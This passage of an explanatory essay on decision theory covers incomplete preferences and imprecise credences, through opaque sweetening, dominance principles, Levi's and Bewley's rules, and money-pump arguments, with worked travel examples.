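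Halevy and colleagues' test assumes less about the transitivity of preferences and also takes into account how people mixed the two bets. Many choices fitted ordinary expected utility with a single probability. Those that did not were almost always inconsistent with the common models that combine several probabilities with complete preferences, and often with a very general class of complete preferences. People also tended to take longer when they reported ranges.

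This is stronger evidence of indecision than a preference for tossing a coin, and the indecision concerns beliefs, since everyone wanted to bet on the larger shape. It does not conflict with Nielsen and Rigotti's result about tastes, which came from gambles that raised doubts about both beliefs and tastes. Halevy and colleagues criticise Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment because its algorithm did not guarantee that answering honestly was in participants' interest, and gave them no way to indicate that they preferred a mixture. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge the incentive problem, but reply that people responded in much the same way to two quite different algorithms.

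### Forcing a choice

A forced choice can make a reasonable person look irrational. Suppose a traveller has no preference between Australia and South America, even when the Australian trip is discounted, and picks at random whenever an agent insists on an answer. The agent asks the traveller to choose between full-price Australia and South America, between discounted Australia and South America, and between the two Australian trips. The traveller always chooses the discounted Australian trip over the full-price one. But a quarter of the time, the traveller will also choose South America over discounted Australia and full-price Australia over South America, which makes the three choices circular.

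Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove a general result of this kind in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They study AI assistants that learn what a person wants from the person's choices. A person choosing between incomparable options may choose differently on different occasions, and an assistant that assumes complete preferences will treat the reversals as evidence of limited rationality. In their model, this may give the assistant less reason to defer to the person. They conclude that the assistant should allow for incomplete preferences.

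The same ambiguity affects experiments in which everyone has to choose. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided a budget between three assets. Each asset paid out in one of three states. People knew that one state had a probability of 1/3, but not how the other 2/3 was split. Only 20 people (13%) made choices that some stable utility function could explain perfectly, and nobody's choices perfectly fitted expected utility with equal probabilities.

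Most of the failures were small, however. Dembo and colleagues score each person by how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove every conflict with a theory. A score of 0.9 means the person wasted up to 10% of the money. Under expected utility, 28.6% of people scored above 0.9, compared with 68.2% under a broad class of theories that allow for several probabilities. These theories treat preferences as complete, so people can respond systematically to unclear probabilities and still be able to choose.

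Everyone had to choose, so the experiment could not test incompleteness directly, but it offers some evidence about where indecision comes from. People's choices were about as consistent with a stable utility function when two of the three probabilities were unknown as they were in a matching experiment where all three were known. If vague beliefs often led people to pick portfolios at random, we might expect less consistency when probabilities are unknown. The result fits Nielsen and Rigotti's finding that precise probabilities do little to remove indecision, though people with vague beliefs could also appear consistent by following a fixed rule of thumb.

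Researchers can avoid some of these problems by accepting "I can't decide" as an answer. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models people with several, possibly conflicting priorities. Such people may have strong reasons on both sides when asked whether a runaway trolley should spare 1,000 strangers or their own mother, but no reason on either side if the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. Forcing an answer hides both the conflict and the indifference. In the paper's simulations, forced answers sometimes led to large errors about what people wanted, and letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed.

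How much a forced choice distorts the results depends on the options. Nielsen and Rigotti think forced choices approximate people's tastes fairly well for simple gambles, because few comparisons left anyone undecided. But when they made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, the share of people who reported at least one incomplete preference rose from 39% to 76%.

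## Choosing under risk when options are not fully comparable

In *Take the sugar*, Caspar Hare (2010) devised a puzzle in which the chooser does not know where each choice leads. In a version adapted to the trips, a travel agent has one ticket to Australia and one to South America. The agent tosses a fair coin to decide which ticket goes in which of two envelopes, then adds $100 to the left one. The traveller has to pick an envelope without knowing how the coin landed.

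| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left envelope | Australia and $100 | South America and $100 |
| Right envelope | South America | Australia |

Like the earlier discount, the $100 is too small to make either trip better than the other. So however the coin landed, the left envelope's contents are not better than the right's. Yet the left envelope offers the same chance of each trip as the right, plus $100. Philosophers call this opaque sweetening.

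### The case for the left envelope

Every admissible way of weighing wildlife against history favours the left envelope. If wildlife has weight w, Australia scores 4 + 4w, South America scores 7 − 2w, and $100 adds 0.2. Given the coin toss, the right envelope has an expected score of 5.5 + w and the left one 5.7 + w, so the traveller can tell that the left is higher without settling on a weight.

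The left envelope also passes a test called stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome it gives a higher chance. In *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), Ralf Bader argues that we should use this test even when some outcomes are not comparable.

Hare also argues by way of a third gamble, which we can picture as a middle envelope:

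1. The middle envelope contains the Australian ticket if the coin landed heads and the South American ticket if it landed tails.
2. However the coin landed, the left envelope contains the same ticket as the middle one, plus $100. So the left is better than the middle.
3. The middle and right envelopes offer the same tickets with the same chances, so they are equally good.
4. So the left envelope is better than the right.

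Rabinowicz defends this argument in his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, and explains why comparing the envelopes one coin result at a time is misleading. A traveller might rank discounted Australia first, then Australia, discounted South America and South America. If the coin landed heads, the left envelope holds the first choice and the right one the last. If it landed tails, the left holds the third choice and the right the second. Whatever numbers fit this ranking, the gap between first and last is larger than the gap between second and third, so the traveller has more to gain from the left envelope than to lose. For someone who ranks both South American trips on top, the gain comes with tails instead. Every complete permissible ranking therefore favours the left envelope, though not always for the same reason.

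### Schoenfield's argument against unanimity

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, rejects the rule behind the calculation with weights. The rule, which she calls Unanimity, is that you ought to choose an option if it has the higher expected value on every admissible combination of credences and values. She argues that it conflicts with a more basic principle, Link. If you are certain that one option will turn out better, Link requires you to choose it, but if you are certain that neither will, you may choose either. The traveller is certain that neither envelope will turn out better, so Link permits taking the right one.

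Schoenfield defends Link by arguing that expected value matters only as a guide to actual value. She says that a theory that requires us to choose the left envelope has "an expected-value fetish". Similarly, if we know that neither kale nor spinach would make us healthier than the other, a doctor who insists on spinach is no longer just looking after our health.

The argument applies equally to incomplete preferences, if we replace "better" with "preferred". Schoenfield thinks that treating the trips as a case of vagueness wouldn't help either, since it would be odd if we determinately ought to take the left envelope while neither envelope's contents were determinately better. She also concludes that theories of imprecise credence need a new decision rule. But Link and Unanimity conflict only if such a theory must also handle outcomes that are on a par. If values are precise, someone who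 is certain that neither outcome will be better knows that the two will be equally good, so every credence function gives the options the same expected value.

The only theory she knows of that satisfies Link is deferentialism, which Hare described and then rejected. It lets the traveller use a different admissible weighting for each result of the coin toss. With a weight of 0.3 on wildlife for heads, the right envelope's South American trip scores 6.4 and the left envelope scores 5.4. With a weight of 0.7 for tails, the right envelope's Australian trip scores 6.8 and the left scores 5.8. The right envelope therefore comes out ahead by one point.

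In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) points out a serious drawback of this freedom. Suppose someone collects both marbles and matchsticks and has no fixed rate for trading one for the other. She is offered a coin toss that will either win her 100 matchsticks or lose her one. These outcomes are easy to compare, since only matchsticks are at stake. But deferentialism permits her to decline, because she may treat matchsticks as almost worthless when she considers winning and as precious when she considers losing.

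### Replies on behalf of the sweetener

In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) respond to the argument that an uninformed traveller need not prefer either envelope, because a fully informed one would have no preference between them. They argue that we cannot adopt every attitude we know our better-informed selves would have. Suppose both envelopes contain the Australian ticket, and a coin toss determines which also gets $100. An uninformed traveller should be indifferent between the envelopes, despite being certain that a fully informed one would not be.

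They also offer a different account of what it means to care about outcomes. On this account, we prefer outcomes for their particular features, which can be added up across the results of the coin, as in the envelopes' average scores, even when they do not determine which outcome is better overall.

| | Average for wildlife | Average for history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left envelope | 6.7 | 5.7 |
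| Right envelope | 6.5 | 5.5 |

The advantages of the two trips cancel out, leaving only the money. Francis and Gustafsson say that a theory that gives no weight to this, because neither outcome is preferred overall, has an "overall-ranking fetish". Each side accuses the other of a fetish for much the same reason, that the other cares about a summary instead of what it summarises.

Their positive argument supports the step that treats the middle and right envelopes as equally good. It starts from cases in which nothing is hard to compare. Imagine an outcome that is worse than either trip in every respect, such as a fortnight stranded at an airport. If the traveller has an even chance of Australia or the airport, it shouldn't matter which of them goes with heads. The same is true of South America and the airport. Now take three equally likely results of some random device, and exchange the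 airport with one trip at a time:

1. Start with Australia, South America and the airport, in that order.
2. Exchange Australia and the airport, which gives the airport, South America, Australia.
3. Exchange the airport and South America, which gives South America, the airport, Australia.
4. Exchange the airport and Australia, which gives South America, Australia, the airport.

No exchange matters, so by transitivity the traveller should be indifferent between the first line-up and the last. These two line-ups differ only in which trip goes with which of the first two results. If we accept Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, we can ignore a result that leads to the same outcome in both, so it doesn't matter whether Australia goes with heads or tails. To avoid this conclusion, Schoenfield would have to give up the sure-thing principle, transitivity, or the harmless-looking claim about the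 airport. That seems to me worse than rejecting Link, whose appeal comes largely from cases where the outcomes can be ranked.

### Dominance arguments against incompleteness itself

Someone who takes the left envelope can still hold that the trips are incommensurable. Lederman gives a case that makes this combination harder to defend. Suppose a trip to India scores 6.4 for wildlife and 5.4 for history, for a total of 5.4 + w, where w is the weight given to wildlife. Australia has a higher total only when w is above about 0.47, and South America only when w is below about 0.53, so neither trip is better than India. But a coin toss between Australia and South America averages 5.5 + w, which is higher than India's total at every weight. Unanimity therefore requires the traveller to prefer the coin toss to India, although neither of its possible results is better than India.

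This violates what Lederman calls Negative Dominance, the principle that we should prefer one gamble to another only if we prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Preferring the left envelope does not violate it, because that envelope may hold the discounted trip to Australia, which is better than the full-price trip that the right one may hold. Many people who would take the left envelope could therefore still accept Negative Dominance.

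Lederman's own example is Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks. She would not swap two marbles for four matchsticks, or two matchsticks for four marbles, but she isn't opposed to either swap. A coin toss between the two swaps would win her, on average, one marble and one matchstick. Lederman shows that she must prefer the toss to keeping what she has if two further principles hold. The first is that a gamble involving only marbles, or only matchsticks, is worth its average to someone who values each item equally and is neutral about risk. The second, Independence, lets us replace part of a gamble with something equally good.

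1. Mira is indifferent between keeping what she has and an even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks. The same goes for marbles.
2. So she is indifferent between keeping what she has and rolling a four-sided die that wins four matchsticks, loses four matchsticks, wins four marbles or loses four marbles.
3. Improve the die by adding four marbles to the result that loses matchsticks, and four matchsticks to the result that loses marbles. She now prefers the die to what she has.
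4. Two results of the improved die win four marbles, and cost her either four matchsticks or none. On average, that is four marbles for two matchsticks. The other two results likewise average out at four matchsticks for two marbles.
5. So the improved die is as good as the coin toss between the swaps, and she should prefer the coin toss to what she has.

Lederman finds this preference hard to explain in someone who doesn't enjoy gambling for its own sake, and develops a theory that keeps Negative Dominance by weakening Independence. A formal companion paper, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), shows that such a theory is consistent. Lederman also has doubts about this theory, and considers whether rational preferences must be complete after all.

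Francis and Gustafsson would give up Negative Dominance. In their example, one job pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, while a "mystery" package offers an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The first job offers $10,000 and five days more than the mystery package does on average, so it is reasonable to prefer it even if we cannot rank it against either version of the package.

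The permissible-rankings model suggests another reply. On every admissible weighting, at least one of Australia and South America is better than India, so every permissible preference for the coin toss is based on a preference for one of its results, though which result it is depends on the ranking. This explains how the coin toss can be better than India, but it doesn't help Mira. She has no settled ranking, so she would prefer the coin toss to what she has without preferring either result to it.

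### Two travellers and one coin

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use Negative Dominance to argue that value is complete. They revised the paper in April 2025 as *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*. Their examples concern whole lives, such as an artist's and a banker's, but we can make the same argument with the trips. A coin flip decides where Ana and Ben go, under one of two schemes.

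| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate trips | Ana to Australia, Ben to South America | Ana to South America, Ben to Australia |
| Same trip | Both to Australia, and Ana gets $100 | Both to South America |

Each of them has an even chance of each trip under either scheme. Under the second, in which they take the same trip, Ana also has a chance of $100, so it is better for Ana and just as good for Ben. It is therefore better overall, according to a principle that Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good. But if the trips are incommensurable, each outcome of this scheme seems incommensurable with each outcome of the other. If both go to Australia, for example, the only differences from Ana going there without Ben are his destination and the $100. Negative Dominance then implies that the second scheme is not better. So if both principles are true, the trips cannot be incommensurable.

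The same reasoning, with never existing in place of the South American trip, counts against views in population ethics on which adding a person with a certain kind of life produces a population incommensurable with the original one. Tarsney and colleagues also show that, with some further assumptions, if the ranking of outcomes is complete, so is the ranking of lotteries, at least for lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities.

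A defender of incommensurability can reject either principle. Under Personal Good, only each person's prospects matter, so egalitarians who care about how equal the final outcome is may reject it. Tarsney and colleagues report that Bader, who noticed the puzzle independently, would reject it. But they think it is more natural for believers in incommensurability to reject Negative Dominance, especially those who understand incommensurability as indeterminacy between complete rankings. They acknowledge that the two principles conflict in some cases with infinitely many possible outcomes, even if every outcome can be ranked. At least one of the principles is therefore false in its unrestricted form, which weakens the argument but doesn't show which to reject in finite cases.

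### What the degrees add

With the weights used earlier for the $100 discount, discounted Australia has a share of 0.55 over South America, and discounted South America has a share of 0.55 over Australia. So the left envelope is slightly favoured whichever way the coin landed. This answers part of Schoenfield's complaint, because the $100 does bring the traveller closer to something better. But we still need a principle that connects shares to reasons for choosing. The obvious one is that we should choose an option if its outcome has a share above one half in every state.

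The principle selects the left envelope but fails in other cases. Suppose there are three equally likely states and three equally weighted rankings. In each state, option A scores 1 point more than option B on two rankings and 5 points less on the third, which is a different ranking in each state. A's share is therefore 2/3 in every state. But on every ranking, A scores 1 point more than B in two states and 5 points less in the other, so its expected score is 1 point lower than B's.

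Averaging the shares over the states is no better. Three gambles from Francis and Gustafsson, adapted to the trips, show why.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gamble 1 | Australia and $100 | South America | Australia |
| Gamble 2 | Australia | Australia and $100 | South America |
| Gamble 3 | South America | Australia | Australia and $100 |

Compared with gamble 2, gamble 1 has a share of 1 in state 1, 0.45 in state 2 and 0.5 in state 3, which averages 0.65. Gamble 2 has the same average share over gamble 3, and gamble 3 over gamble 1. Our preferences would have to be circular, even though all three gambles offer the same prizes with the same chances.

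If each ranking comes with utilities, it is safer to evaluate the whole gamble under each ranking and then count the rankings. The left envelope's share is then 1, and the 0.55 is not needed. Degrees matter when the rankings differ on the gamble as a whole. Suppose the coin had a 60% chance of tails, making the left envelope more likely to hold the South American ticket. The left envelope would then be ahead only on rankings that give wildlife a weight below about 0.67. If the weights were spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, its share would be about 0.92, making it almost better. What to do would then depend on the decision rule.

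### Levi's rule

Isaac Levi's rule permits any option that comes out best on at least one admissible combination of credences and values. Hare's prospectism is a similar rule for incomplete preferences. It forbids taking the right-hand envelope in the original puzzle, since no weighting ranks it first, but allows either envelope when the coin is biased. It also lets the traveller choose either trip when the tickets are visible.

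Levi's rule is stricter than Bewley's unanimity rule. If Australia, South America and India are all available, Levi's rule forbids India because at every weight one of the other trips scores higher. Bewley's rule compares options in pairs, so it would not rule out India, since neither of the other trips is better than it. Levi's verdict seems right for someone who could toss a coin between the other two trips, but it is harder to justify for someone who could not.

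Degrees do not affect which options Levi's rule permits. A trip with a share of 0.01 is as permissible as one with a share of 0.99, so long as it is best on some ranking. The rule fits the idea that people may act on any permissible preference, but it does not help the traveller choose among the permissible trips.

### Choosing the almost better

We could instead require people to choose whatever is almost better. With the biased coin, this rule selects the left envelope. But consider the earlier series from the grand hotel to the tent. If a share of two thirds of the rankings is enough, a traveller with the grand hotel must swap it for the good hotel, then for the guesthouse and then for the tent, which every ranking puts below the grand hotel. With a stricter threshold, the same problem arises in a longer series.

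Arrhenius and Stefánsson point out that the sequence argument for the Repugnant Conclusion can also be restated with "more choiceworthy than" in place of "better than". But the restated argument works only if "more choiceworthy than" is transitive, which someone who accepts the rule must deny. If all four holidays are on offer together, each is almost worse or worse than another, so the rule permits none of them. Foresight can help when the offers come one at a time. A traveller who knows that exactly three are coming can see that moving to the guesthouse would lead to the tent. The good hotel is above the tent in two of the three rankings, so it makes sense to accept the first swap and stop there. But this doesn't help a traveller who doesn't know that more offers are coming.

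### Averaging over the set

Averaging each option's utility over the admissible rankings always gives an answer. If the weights are evenly spread, the average weight on wildlife is 0.5, and the two full-price trips tie at exactly 6. A one-cent discount on either trip would then make it the better choice. Similarly, averaging a credal set that runs evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 gives a precise credence of 0.5 in rain. Averaging restores completeness in both cases, so neither can still serve as an example for the small-improvement argument.

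Averaging values also raises a problem that averaging probabilities does not. Every probability function gives certainty a value of 1 and impossibility a value of 0, but nothing fixes the scale of a utility function. Suppose we average over two weightings, 0.7 and 0.3. On the first, Australia scores 6.8 and South America 5.6. On the second, Australia scores 5.2 and South America 6.4. Both options average 6. If we multiply the second pair of scores by 10, the preferences they represent stay the same, but South America has the higher average.

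If we create a common scale by fixing the values of two outcomes on every ranking, as Hare does in his statement of deferentialism, the result depends on which outcomes we fix. Suppose a trip with no wildlife or history counts as 0 on every ranking. If a trip with 10 for wildlife and nothing for history counts as 1, South America scores higher, by 1.47 to 1.35. If a trip with 10 for history and nothing for wildlife counts as 1 instead, Australia scores higher, by 1.50 to 1.39. Using the original scores avoids this problem only by assuming that a point means the same thing on every weighting.

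A traveller might use averages only to choose between trips, without claiming that the trip with the higher average is better. The trips would remain incommensurable in value, but the traveller's choices would look just like those of someone with a complete ranking.

### Two bets and a money pump

Rules that leave people free to choose within a range can also leave them worse off than they could have been over a series of choices. The best-known example for credences comes from Adam Elga, who argued in 2010 that credences should be precise. One bet loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not. The other reverses these payoffs. Someone who knows that both bets will be offered, one right after the other, can make $5 for certain by accepting both.

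If the person's credences in rain run from 0.3 to 0.7, each bet has an expected value somewhere between −$2.50 and $7.50. Levi's rule permits refusing each bet when it is offered, so it permits refusing both and passing up a sure $5. A person with a precise credence could not reasonably refuse both, because refusing the first bet makes sense only with a credence of at least 0.6, and refusing the second only with a credence of at most 0.4.

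Incomplete preferences lead to a parallel problem, known as a money pump, as in the earlier pair of swaps from discounted Australia to South America and then to full-price Australia.

| | Elga's bets | The money pump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The choices | Refuse both bets | Accept both swaps |
| Why each is permitted | Some credence function favours it | Some ranking favours it |
| The result | Nothing instead of a sure $5 | The same trip for $100 more |

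Martin Peterson added another step in 2015, in which the traveller pays a small fee to get the discounted trip back, and so ends up with the original ticket and less money. According to Kaivanto's *Ensemble prospectism* (2017), Peterson concluded that no theory of rationality can permit a series of choices known in advance to lead to a sure loss.

Bewley's inertia assumption prevents the money pump. A traveller who gives up a ticket only for something preferable will keep the discounted ticket to Australia. But the same assumption makes things worse with Elga's bets, because someone who prefers neither bet to the status quo will refuse both. Someone who instead accepts every permissible offer will collect the $5 but be money-pumped.

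A better remedy is to choose a plan and keep to it. Accepting both bets is better than refusing both, and keeping the discounted ticket is better than ending with the full-price one, so a rational plan rules out both worse outcomes. Elga objects that someone who has just refused the first bet has the same prospects from the second as someone who was never offered the first, and asks why only one of them should have to accept it. A defender of plans has to reply that what we have already turned down can matter, as Chang says about parity. Alternatively, the person could choose one credence or ranking from the set and act on it throughout, while recognising that another would have been equally reasonable.

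One can also deny that the losses show the preferences themselves to be irrational. A traveller with circular preferences prefers each swap that leads to the loss, whereas one with incomplete preferences could have refused at any point. Francis and Gustafsson accept that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against circular preferences. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley uses a choice between a scuba-diving holiday and a safari to argue that people can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time. On this view, the link between what we prefer and what we may rationally choose is subtler than philosophers usually assume.

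Kaivanto proposes to settle such comparisons by a vote among the possible complete rankings. If we know only that discounted Australia is better than full-price Australia, three complete rankings are possible, and discounted Australia is above South America in two of them. The traveller should therefore keep the discounted ticket, and the money pump never starts. But the result depends on counting each ranking equally, so adding several discounted South American trips to the list could reverse it.

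The idea works better with weights than with a count. Discounted Australia has a share of 0.55 over South America, so a traveller who follows the majority will not swap it. If credences are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, each of Elga's bets has a positive expected value on 75% of them, so someone following the same rule accepts both bets and collects the $5. But majority preferences can form a cycle, as they did with Kenya, Peru and Japan. A traveller with a ticket to Japan who follows the rule would pay a dollar to swap it for Peru, another for Kenya and a third to return to Japan. The majority rule requires these swaps, whereas Levi's rule only permits them.
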